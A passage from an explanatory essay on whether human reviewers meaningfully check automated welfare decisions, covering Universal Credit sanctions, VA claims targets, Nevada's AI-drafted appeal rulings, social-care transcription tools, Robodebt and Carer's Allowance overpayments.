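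Reviewing a random sample seems worth the effort, but the sample may be too small to give precise error rates for small groups. If about 20% of claims are wrong, a simple random sample of 3,998 gives the overall error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute only about 200 claims, so its margin of error would be 5.5 points. The agency can draw extra claims from small groups and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

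Reviewing a random sample of cases doesn't correct the officials' own mistakes. Michigan's fraud investigators, who relied on averaged wages, would have applied the same faulty method to randomly chosen claims. Some of the sample therefore needs a second review by people who work from the original evidence and don't know what the first official decided.

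## Interviews and case files from Universal Credit

In Universal Credit, two officials handle most sanctions, which are cuts in payment for breaking a condition of the benefit. One official refers the case to the other, who decides it and usually knows the claimant only through the file the first one sent. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from claimants and their advisers, because researchers rarely get access to the staff.

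### Software, work coaches and decision makers

Most claimants manage their benefit through an online account. It shows their payments, lists tasks as "to-dos" and includes a journal for exchanging messages with staff. Software collects employees' earnings from HMRC and calculates the award each month.

Work coaches, the caseworkers in jobcentres, set the conditions that claimants must meet. The DWP had 15,180 of them in October 2026, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Jobcentres* (2026). At the start of a claim, the coach and the claimant agree a Claimant Commitment, which records what the claimant has to do, such as attend meetings or spend a set number of hours a week applying for jobs. Most claimants are exempt from sanctions because of their health, caring duties or earnings. *Benefit Sanctions Statistics* (Webster, 2026) puts the number who could be sanctioned at 2.04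 million out of 8.4 million in January 2026.

If a claimant breaks a condition, the coach can refer the case to a decision maker, who works separately and decides whether to impose a sanction. A sanction usually removes the whole standard allowance, the basic part of the benefit, but leaves any help with rent. Decision makers imposed 629,249 sanctions in the year to October 2025, and the official reason for about 90% of them was missing or not taking part in an interview.

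### One award, from payday to payment

No official needs to touch an employee's monthly award for the department to pay it.

| Step | Can DWP staff change the result? |
|---|---|
| The employer reports a wage to HMRC | No, the employer has to correct its own report |
| HMRC passes the figure to the DWP's software | No |
| The software adds up the month's earnings and calculates the award | Not routinely |
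| The claimant sees a statement in her account | Yes, if she disputes the earnings and the report proves wrong |
| The department pays her | Yes, if she asks for a review and the regulations allow a different result |

The last row matters because an award can be unfair even when every figure is correct. Suppose a single mother earns £1,200 a month, paid on the 30th. Her assessment period, the month over which the software counts her earnings, runs from the 30th to the 29th. With no earnings, she would be awarded £1,500. The software ignores the first £400 of her wages and deducts 55p for every pound above that, so she normally receives £1,060.

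One month the 30th is a Saturday, so her employer pays her on Friday the 29th. The software then counts two wages in one assessment period and none in the next.

| | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | £1,060 | £1,060 | £2,120 |
| Both wages in the first period | £400 | £1,500 | £1,900 |

She loses £220, which is 55% of the £400 allowance that she couldn't use in the month without a wage. She also has to live for a month on £400 of benefit after her employer paid her one day early.

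Four single mothers took this problem to the Court of Appeal, which ruled in 2020 that the DWP's failure to fix it was irrational. The court accepted the DWP's reading of the regulations, under which earnings counted in the period when the claimant received them. An official who noticed two paydays in one period therefore had no lawful way to correct the award. Like the Michigan investigators who checked averaged wages, the official could only have confirmed that the software had followed the rule. The DWP changed the regulations later that year, and staff can now move one of a monthly-paid worker's two wages into another period.

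### Faults in the design

The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) studied the digital system by reviewing about 2,500 cases from its Early Warning System, which collects problems that advisers encounter. It also interviewed 13 advisers and 28 claimants. Mears and Howes (2023), in *You reap what you code*, compared how the system handles claims, decisions and disputes with what the law requires. In an article with the same title, Mears (2024) accepts that digitalisation has many potential benefits and argues that better design would have avoided the breaches of law the research found.

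Disability Rights UK summarises the design changes CPAG recommends. CPAG wants the DWP to stop overwriting payment statements when it changes an award, and to let claimants compare the old version with the new one. If staff corrected the mother's £400 payment to £1,060 and the new statement replaced the old, she would struggle to show what the department had originally decided. An auditor counting wrong awards would have the same problem. CPAG also wants decision letters to explain decisions better and the DWP to publish the system's source code.

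Advisers don't report claims that go smoothly, so 2,500 of their cases can't show how often awards are wrong. The cases are better evidence of how a fault arises. If the software can't do something the law requires, a single well-documented case may be enough to prove it, and every claimant in the same position is at risk.

In *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, Griffiths draws on research with couples who claim the benefit to suggest that automated assessment and payment may create extra administrative work for claimants. She also worries that a rigid system limits which policies a government can adopt. The double-payday case partly supports her, since the department defended the old rule in court by citing the advantages of automated calculation. But the department changed the rule within months of losing, so the software had been less of an obstacle than the department's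 unwillingness to make an exception.

Amnesty International's *Too much technology, not enough empathy* concludes more broadly that digital technology has in many cases caused further hardship in a system that was already inadequate. That may well be right, but it is hard to tell from accounts of hardship how much the software caused and how much came from low payments and strict conditions. A sanction, for example, leaves someone equally short of money whether software or an official calculates it.

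### What a decision maker learns about a missed appointment

Suppose a man misses a telephone appointment because his phone has broken. He should get a "Tell Us Why" to-do in his account, with seven days to explain. His work coach can accept the reason herself if it matches one on a prescribed list. If it doesn't, or if staff have already accepted his reasons three times, she has to refer the case. According to the JUSTICE and AJC report *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, she must first discuss it with her team leader.

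The decision maker then considers whether the man had a "good reason". Legislation doesn't define the term, and the official guidance on it is 111 pages long.

Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025) examines how this process worked for people in Birmingham and Coventry who got help from a local law centre. The centre received 316 enquiries and recorded details of 119 sanctions, and researchers interviewed 14 of the claimants. They found that whatever made someone miss an appointment could also stop them explaining why. For example, someone who is in hospital or has a broken phone may not see the to-do.

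Claimants who did reply often wrote only a sentence or two, because the to-do didn't ask for more and nobody told them which facts mattered. Decision makers usually had no direct contact with claimants and relied on what the work coach passed on. "If they'd have phoned me, I could have… explained the situation," one claimant said. When claimants gave a fuller account later, the department sometimes doubted it, even though its own form had encouraged a short answer.

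Claimants also seemed to have no chance to tell the decision maker that the condition itself was unsuitable. If a coach had set appointments that a sick man could not reliably attend, the file might contain only his reason for missing the latest one.

According to *Universal Credit sanctions statistics*, the DWP's guide to its figures, work coaches normally gather the claimant's reasons, but the decision maker gathers them from the claimant if an outside employment provider makes the referral. The department could use a similar procedure when a coach's file contains little information.

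### Does the second official provide an independent check?

A DWP spokesperson told Big Issue that sanctions come from "an independent process" that takes a person's circumstances into account. Separating the coach from the decision maker offers some protection, because a coach who has lost patience with a claimant can't sanction him on her own, and the decision maker doesn't have to face him at the next appointment. But this doesn't show how often decision makers catch a bad referral.

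The only national approval rate comes from the live service, an older version of Universal Credit. DWP's *Benefit sanctions statistics to April 2022 (experimental)* (2022) reports that 53.1% of original decisions since August 2015 led to a sanction. The figure would have been much higher if decision makers had been rubber-stamping referrals.

The other 46.9% include cases in which a decision maker accepted the claimant's reason, but also referrals that were cancelled as inappropriate or put on hold because the person had left the benefit. A decision maker who refuses to sanction may still agree with the coach, because under the current guidance a coach has to refer a reason that isn't on the list, even if she finds it convincing.

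Nobody outside the DWP can tell whether decision makers approve half of all sanction referrals or nearly all of them under the current system, which has covered all claimants since April 2019. The department said in 2022 that its system didn't record decisions not to impose a sanction, and its guidance still reported this gap in February 2025.

Reviews and appeals provide some evidence about the sanctions that caseworkers approve. A claimant must first ask the department to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The table gives national figures for the older system and results from the law centre's cases.

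| Challenge | Period or number of cases | Decided for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviews, national | 2015–2020 | At most 31% |
| Appeals, national | August 2015 – October 2017 | 81% |
| Internal reviews, law centre | 77 | 39% |
| Appeals, law centre | 36 | 86% |

Claimants win most appeals, but very few appeal. Public Law Project's *Benefit Sanctions* (2022) cites government data from 2018 in which 16% of sanctioned people asked for a review and 0.3% appealed. Out of 1,000 sanctions, that would mean 160 reviews and 3 appeals. At national success rates, up to 50 sanctions would be overturned at review and 2 or 3 on appeal. About 950 would stand, including 840 that no one had reviewed.

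This rough calculation shows why 86% is not an estimate of the share of sanctions that are wrong. The people who appealed may have had the strongest cases, while others may have given up on good ones. Public Law Project acknowledges that claimants who reached the law centre may not be typical, and suspects that many unjustified sanctions go unchallenged. That seems likely, but these figures can't show how many.

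Claimants won 31 of the law centre's 36 appeals, but a judge decided only 11 of those 31. In the other 20, the DWP dropped the sanction before the hearing, after one of its own officials concluded, without meeting the claimant, that it should be removed. The official may have had a better file by then, because an adviser had helped to prepare it. The official may also have read the file more carefully, knowing that the department might have to defend the decision in front of a judge.

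Advice appeared to make a large difference at the review stage. Half of the requests that the law centre supported succeeded (28 of 56), compared with 2 of the 21 that people made alone. The true gap is probably smaller, because people whose own requests succeeded had little reason to contact the law centre and so would be missing from its records.

Even a successful challenge comes too late to prevent the hardship. Reviews took a median of 48 days, and appeals that reached a hearing took another 132. The median sanction lasted 35 days, which costs a single adult aged 25 or over about £460 at the 2025–26 rate. Many sanctions run until the claimant does what the department requires, such as booking a new appointment, and then for a further fixed period. Some in the study lasted longer because staff were wrong about when the claimant had complied.

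The evidence therefore gives limited support to the claim that the second official is an independent check. She has her own authority and evidently used it in the older system. But she depends on the coach for most of the facts, so she is better placed to notice that a claimant's reason meets the legal test than to discover that nobody properly asked for one. JUSTICE and AJC report that an earlier trial of changes to the sanctions process had some effect on the quality of coaches' evidence, though decision makers varied in how far they engaged with claimants. The DWP could test this further by having decision makers telephone a random group of claimants before deciding, then comparing how many sanctions were imposed, and how many were later overturned on review, with the results for claimants who were not telephoned.

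### Discretion before the referral

Work coaches can prevent a sanction by setting a condition that the claimant is able to meet. *No-one left behind*, a paper on claimants with complex needs by the think tank IPPR, describes how coaches should use their judgement within the guidance to fit conditions to the person. For instance, a coach might ask a mother to attend while her children are at school, which could prevent a missed appointment that a decision maker would otherwise have to judge.

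Coaches appear to have this freedom only within narrow limits. *They're Not Thinking on the Same Side We Are* (2025), based on interviews with ten work coaches and 67 parents, found that policy left coaches little room to personalise their support. Assumptions about parents still influenced what coaches expected, with greater demands on mothers and outdated ideas about fathers. More discretion would let coaches make better allowances for families, but it would also give those assumptions more influence.

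Coaches also use discretion when someone misses an appointment. Webster describes the department's own research on a pilot that required claimants to attend the jobcentre every day for two weeks. Coaches applied the guidance on missed appointments inconsistently and were sometimes reluctant to sanction people. Webster thinks this was because useful support depends on a good relationship with the claimant. Claimants interviewed for *Found Anything Yet* (2025), a Citizens Advice report, said the risk of a sanction undermined their trust in their coaches.

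When a coach quietly rebooks an appointment, there is no referral to count. The sanction figures therefore leave out some of the protection that coaches provide, just as Poland's override rate left out counsellors who changed a profile by choosing the answers. The figures also leave out any favouritism, since two people could give the same excuse to different coaches and only one be referred to a decision maker.

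Other claimants met staff who couldn't or wouldn't accommodate them. One man in the Public Law Project study had a medical appointment at the same time as an interview meant to end his sanction. He said staff told him to attend the interview or risk another sanction, so he cancelled the medical appointment. A claimant with a poor short-term memory asked for reminders the day before each appointment instead of a week ahead, but learned that this wasn't possible. Even a sympathetic coach might have been unable to help the second claimant without a change to the system.

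Extra checks on coaches may have changed the reasons they recorded for sanctions. The share recorded as for missed interviews rose from 72.7% in September 2018 to 94.8% that November. Webster suggests that this could have coincided with the introduction of the Sanctions Assurance Framework, a set of controls that includes the discussion with a team leader. A missed interview is easier to prove than a half-hearted job search, so staff with more checks to complete may have switched to the simpler reason. He calls this only a hypothesis, because the DWP has never published the date when jobcentres began using the framework. If he is right, the checks made the records less informative about why people were sanctioned.

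Researchers could ask coaches about this directly, but ten interviews can't represent more than 15,000 staff. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) covers a larger survey, with 4,744 responses from PCS union members who work at the department. One wrote that vulnerable people often "receive inappropriate sanctions". The survey shows that at least some of the people running the system doubt that its safeguards work, but it can't show how common such sanctions are, because the union was campaigning for more staff and its members chose whether to respond.

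## Caseloads, quotas and the time left for review

Too little time can make human review a formality even when every official is careful and unbiased. Polish counsellors, for example, had about five minutes for a whole interview. Agreeing with a system usually closes the case, while disagreeing takes evidence, often a written reason and perhaps a supervisor's approval. An official with a queue to clear therefore has a reason to agree, whatever she thinks of the software.

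### How many flags a team can check

Suppose ten officers work seven hours each, which gives them 4,200 minutes, and the system sends them 350 flags. A full check takes 30 minutes and a confirmation takes 5. If the team must close every flag that day, and *x* is the number that get a full check, then

30*x* + 5(350 − *x*) = 4,200,

so *x* = 98. The officers can fully check 28% of the flags and must confirm the other 252 after a quick look. That averages 12 minutes a flag, about what the Douglas County teams spent on a referral. Checking every flag fully would take 25 officers.

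Small changes in staffing have a large effect on the number of full checks, because officers first have to spend 5 minutes per flag on quick confirmations. If two of the ten officers are off sick, full checks fall by about a third, from 98 to 64.

If 70 of the flags are false and the officers choose which to check at random, they will find about 20 false flags and confirm the other 50. Experienced officers can do better if a quick look tells them which flags are doubtful. In principle, 98 full checks are enough to catch all 70. But a false flag that looks convincing on the opening screen is likely to get only the quick look.

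Rejecting a flag also takes time, so the more mistakes the system makes, the fewer flags officers can check. If each rejection adds 15 minutes of paperwork, the team can fully check only 87 flags when a fifth are false, and 75 when half are.

### Saving overrides for later

Managers may also tolerate only a limited number of overrides, a constraint that Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model in *Budgeting Discretion*. In their model, the default gives a scarce housing place to the neediest household, and a caseworker's override gives it to another household that would benefit more.

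Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the greatest total benefit she can expect with *t* cases and *k* overrides left. She should override in the present case only if the gain is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it. Suppose she has two cases and one override left. Half of all cases offer no gain from an override, and the rest offer an average gain of 10 points. A saved override is worth 5 points, so she should accept the default now if overriding would gain only 4. She has noticed a better outcome and sensibly leaves it alone.

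Pokharel and his co-authors also prove that, in their model, how often she overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should wait for them, but if the gains are all similar, she should use her overrides early.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers' overrides shifted towards a type of housing when places in it had just opened up, and peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers reconstructed the default rule from past decisions, and staffing or intake schedules could explain the timing. But the idea of a limited allowance fits the Allegheny screeners' worry about overriding too often.

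### Production targets in veterans' claims

Staff who process American veterans' disability claims work to production targets. VA Office of Inspector General (2011), the watchdog for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), found that they often failed to send inadequate medical reports on brain injuries back to hospitals because of pressure to meet these targets. Sending a report back delayed the claim. VA Office of Inspector General (2013) gave the same explanation and found errors in 31% of the brain-injury claims it reviewed.

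In an extreme recent case, one senior employee in Philadelphia gave final approval to about 85,300 claims in three years, 19 times the national average for the job. The employee had to check each proposed decision against the file and release it. Colleagues, not an algorithm, proposed the decisions, but the task resembled the one that agencies give to human reviewers of software. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), the employee averaged 4.7 minutes per claim, compared with 21 for others in the role.

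The inspectors could see which documents the employee had opened. For about 15,600 decisions in the first half of 2024, the employee opened only 28 claim applications and six military separation records. For about 300 decisions, the employee opened nothing. Some 91% of the opened documents were written explanations of the decisions, which can't show that a colleague overlooked part of a claim. Similarly, a benefit officer who reads only the software's explanation of a flag can't tell from it whether the software overlooked something.

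In a random sample of 32 decisions, 27 had at least one error (84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 93%). Some errors were procedural and didn't affect anyone's benefits. The sample covered only this employee's work, so it doesn't show how many errors a colleague taking 21 minutes would have missed.

Local managers had reason to leave the arrangement alone, because the employee's completed claims made up 36% to 56% of the office's annual goal. That goal was part of the director's performance standards and sometimes affected bonuses. When a district director objected that the pace was "not physically possible", local leaders replied that the claims were mostly simple and that a supervisor had screened them first. They did limit approvals to eight to ten an hour, but that still left only six to eight minutes for each.

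The employee also met the official accuracy standard, which was based on reviews of about three random cases a month. Such a small sample can miss rare errors but should easily reveal errors that occur in most files. The reviewers used a checklist of tasks, so a file with one mistake may still have scored well.

Automated help can create a similar conflict between speed and checking. In December 2021 the department introduced software that gathers blood-pressure readings from treatment records into a summary sheet. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) emphasises that staff must still search and review the relevant evidence. A claims processor who does so repeats much of the work the sheet was meant to save. Inspectors found that 37% of the sheets in one sample of 30 and 57% in another were deficient, and that the faults led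 to wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 claims. Staff therefore seem to have made wrong decisions on more than half of the claims with deficient sheets.

Inspectors also examine cases in which staff reject the software's output. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that 37% of 26,600 overrides in two categories were unwarranted or lacked proper justification. Only about 5,200, or 20% of all the overrides, were unwarranted, and another 4,700 or so appear to have had poor paperwork. A review of overrides can't measure how often staff followed a warning they should have rejected, and it gives them another reason to follow warnings. The office also found that quality review was less rigorous for automated claims than for traditional ones.

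### Does pressure change judgement as well?

Heavy caseloads can leave too little time for review even without automation bias, but time pressure may add some. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. He reports that people in his own research came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. He gives no effect sizes, and the finding concerns a growing habit of reliance rather than time pressure.

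The laboratory experiments on public decisions described earlier don't show whether officers confirm false flags because of automation bias or lack of time, because their participants had no backlog. An agency could test this by giving officers the same files with the same planted errors, but randomly allowing them 5, 12 or 30 minutes for each. It should also record which documents they open. An officer who confirms a false flag without opening the payslip may have run out of time, in which case more time would help. If an officer opens the payslip, sees another person's name and still confirms the flag, automation bias is a better explanation, and more time might not help.

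### Nevada's draft rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state's employment department planned to have Google's generative AI read the transcript and evidence and draft the ruling. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that officials said this would cut the writing time from several hours to five minutes in some cases. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it, but otherwise has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Investigating is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it also makes revising a draft more trouble than signing it.

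Reports of large gains from Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals appeared before the tool was in routine use. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported a 30-fold increase in speed and 99.99% accuracy. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for an award, claimed that decisions took up to 75% less time. But in March 2026 the department was still preparing to launch the tool, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents. The department's director said staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking longer than expected.

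By then the department had also changed its time estimate. The tool would take five minutes, and human review would add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a case took between 10 minutes and several hours. A referee would therefore save no time on the simplest appeals, but could save two and a half hours or more on one that used to take three hours.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the time savings would come only "if the review is very cursory". This goes a little too far, because a referee can save time on writing and still read the evidence. She may also remember the hearing, which gives her information that isn't in the draft. But if an appeal used to take three hours because the evidence was complicated, half an hour may be too short to check whether the draft handles it properly.

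The contract requires a success rate of 90%, as judged by state workers. At that rate, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. If the tool invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected, because a Nevada court that hears a further appeal can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's.

*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says that the department has since launched the tool and argues that referees who keep rejecting drafts will come to be seen as a bottleneck. That is plausible, but the piece includes no testimony from referees and no figures on how often they change a draft. The department could help by publishing how long referees spend on each draft, how many drafts they change and how many signed rulings are later overturned.

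### Case notes that write themselves

Social workers increasingly use language models to write up meetings. CARE (2026), drawing on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care. The tools record conversations and turn them into transcripts or summaries. Somerset Council tried one with 20 staff, and practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. They finished assessments and reports 65% faster.

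These headline figures measure how quickly staff finished, not how long they spent checking or what they missed. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). So few interviews can't establish how common errors are, but some errors are serious. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

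A social worker who attended the meeting would probably notice an invented suicide warning if she read the note. Something the tool left out, such as a child's hesitation before answering a question, is harder to notice. To be sure that the note of an hour-long visit is complete, she might have to replay the whole recording, whereas approving the note takes a moment. The next caseworker to open the file, who wasn't at the meeting, is even less likely to spot the gap.

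The social worker is responsible for the note either way. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely on how accurate the tools are and what having a human in the loop means. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* warns of professional or legal consequences for mistakes. This risk is a reason to check carefully, but it doesn't give social workers more time to do so.

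For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families in the system too long. They used language models to find evidence in case notes that families were meeting their goals. The models could signal progress, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, and practitioners most wanted help with these. Staff who read only the notes such a tool selects may overlook the cases that need the most thought.

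### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these tools argue that they free staff for the cases that need a person, and there is some evidence for this. Almost all the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study reported meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) lists better relationships with clients among these benefits. Speed also matters to the people waiting. Nevada had more than 40,000 outstanding appeals in 2023, and a correct ruling may come too late to save someone's home.

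In the earlier example, a tool that cut a full check from 30 minutes to 20 would let the ten officers fully check 163 of the 350 flags instead of 98. But if the agency used the time saved to reduce the team to seven, they could fully check only 79. Whether the tool increases or reduces scrutiny therefore depends on how managers use the time it saves.

The Philadelphia figures suggest that clearing some cases quickly can give colleagues a little more time for the others. While one employee rushed through mostly simple claims, the office's other senior staff averaged 23.6 minutes per claim, about two and a half minutes more than the national average. They may have been more thorough, or they may just have had harder claims. But the quick approvals let through a great many errors.

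Some savings also come from reducing contact with claimants. In a press release from the vendor Novatio Solutions, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a Utah official hopes that AI interviews and case summaries will reduce follow-up calls to claimants. Fewer calls are welcome if the calls only collected dates, but in Allegheny County, phone calls gave screeners information that helped them recognise misleading scores.

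Government Technology notes that councils' own evaluations of transcription tools focus on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care. To find out how staff use any time a tool saves, an agency could introduce it in randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest. It would need to record staffing, caseloads, the documents officials opened, and the calls and visits they made. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the tool could then re-examine a random sample of hard cases from both groups. If the saved time went to hard cases, staff with the tool should spend longer on them and make fewer mistakes. The agency would have to define a hard case before the trial, perhaps by the number of disputed facts, because the tool could change which cases take longest.

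## Inquiry evidence on staff warnings that managers did not act on

Caseworkers who have no time to correct each error a system makes can still tell their managers that the errors keep happening. Researchers seldom learn how managers respond, but a public inquiry can demand the managers' emails. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses.

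A dated email can prove that a manager received a warning while there was still time to act on it. Testimony can cover telephone calls that left no record, but witnesses are recalling events from years earlier and may have reputations to protect.

### A debt created by averaging

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of its inquiry into the officials involved. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the Centrelink benefit offices, compared the income people reported each fortnight with the yearly pay their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match, DHS asked the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain it, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights, much as Michigan's fraud system spread quarterly pay over weeks.

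Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. Her employer's tax record gives the right total but lists the job as lasting all year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | What happened | What the software assumed |
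|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight, July–December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay per fortnight, January–June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

An automatic 10% penalty would bring the total to $6,435. If the employer had recorded that the job ended in December, there would have been no debt, because the software often averaged pay over the employment dates it received. But DHS could raise the debt without anyone confirming those dates.

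### The checks that DHS removed

Before Robodebt, DHS had matched tax records for years and had sometimes averaged pay. Robodebt changed the work staff did between finding a mismatch and raising a debt. The Royal Commission's report, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes five differences.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
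| Tax office pay data | A reason to look into the case | The main evidence of income, even if unconfirmed |
| Who gathered other evidence | An officer, who contacted the person, read the file and could demand information from the employer | The person accused |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic unless DHS accepted other evidence |
| Human involvement | An officer worked on the case | None, in most cases, if the plan worked |
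| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

The savings depended on removing officers from the process. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog that quotes the commission's report. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which officers would have needed about 43 years to review at that pace. The commission also thought that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the real overpayments in those years. If so, the remaining mismatches were less likely to reveal debts, and DHS was about to examine them less carefully.

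According to Self Employed Australia's extracts, the results of a pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. DHS went ahead despite these results.

Officers who still handled cases may have had little power to correct them. In January 2017 an unnamed Centrelink worker told a journalist that DHS did not allow staff to check the automated result against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. If that was true, an officer handling the woman's case would have had to ignore a payslip in her file. The worker also reported that the system sometimes counted the same income twice because it treated two records of one employer as two employers.

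Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after the allegations reached him, and none of them dealt with incorrect debts. A media statement called the worker's claims "incorrect", although DHS had recognised that it needed to add a manual check. The commission took that check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

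### Fifteen debts a week

Six former contract officers claimed that team leaders wanted at least 15 debts a week and that DHS effectively fired people who missed their targets, according to YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*. DHS denied setting weekly debt targets. Both accounts could be true if team leaders turned a general demand for savings into a target for each officer.

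There is better evidence of general pressure to meet targets. The Royal Commission found that decision makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. Karen Harfield, DHS's general manager for customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, The Canberra Times reported. If a quota counts only debts, an officer falls behind by taking the time to establish that someone owes nothing.

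### Colleen Taylor's emails

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, took her concerns to her supervisor and the help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A year later the robodebt scheme was still operating, and she had begun to suspect that someone was misleading Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official. In February 2017 she emailed Campbell about "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts.

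Taylor retired that July. The Canberra Times reports that she had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and that her warnings were ignored. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems no matter who raised them, according to The Northern Daily Leader.

Taylor's email is unusually good evidence because it made a claim that Campbell could have checked. A month earlier, an internal DHS briefing had stated the opposite: "The methodology for assessing and calculating a debt has not changed." The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, quotes the briefing in full. The report says that officials had averaged income since at least 1981, so the briefing was right in a narrow sense that the method wasn't new. But officers no longer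 looked for evidence before raising a debt, which was the change that mattered to people like the woman in the example. Campbell could have checked for this change by asking for one case file from 2014 and one from 2016.

### Doubts among the managers

Harfield sent that briefing to her superior on 4 January 2017, but specialists had drafted it and she knew almost nothing about averaging. Around the same time, she suggested by telephone that DHS declare a major incident and re-examine the scheme's assumptions. By her account, her superior angrily dismissed the idea and told her to do as she was told. There is no recording to confirm this, but other officials who had worked under the superior described her management to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in very similar terms.

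Barry Jackson, who was acting as secretary while Campbell was on leave, also had doubts. He noticed that people justified averaging by saying that DHS had always done it, so he asked what legal authority there was for it. Two days later he asked again by email. The answer was that averaging was "at least in the policy" and that working out the legal position would be very complex. DHS's lawyers made the question their top priority for the following week, but the department's most senior specialist in social security law was on holiday.

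The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the department claimed that DHS had since changed its plans to address this. The Royal Commission called that claim plainly false, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, one of the officials it investigated, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman concluded in April that year that the system complied with law and policy. Robodebt continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

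Even with this much evidence, it is easier to establish what officials received than what they understood or intended. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the original Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept silent. The National Anti-Corruption Commission used many of the same documents, questioned more than 40 witnesses, and found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because staying silent isn't necessarily corrupt in law. According to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024), a separate taskforce found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

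### Unread alerts about carers' earnings

Britain's Carer's Allowance went wrong in a different way, because the government had accurate pay data but its staff didn't look at much of it. In 2025–26 the benefit paid £83.30 a week to people who spent at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. A carer who earned more than £196 in a week, after tax and certain expenses, lost the whole payment for that week. If she went £1 over the limit every week, she would owe £333 if someone told her after four weeks, but about £4,330 if nobody told her for a year.

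Since autumn 2018, HMRC's payroll data have generated alerts when a carer appears to earn too much. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*, found that DWP staff processed only about half of these alerts between 2020–21 and 2023–24. DWP's business case had planned for enough staff to process only 50% of the alerts because that was enough to meet the savings target. Between 2016 and 2018, an earlier system found an average of 3,220 cases a month that were worth investigating, but DWP asked the team to investigate only 380.

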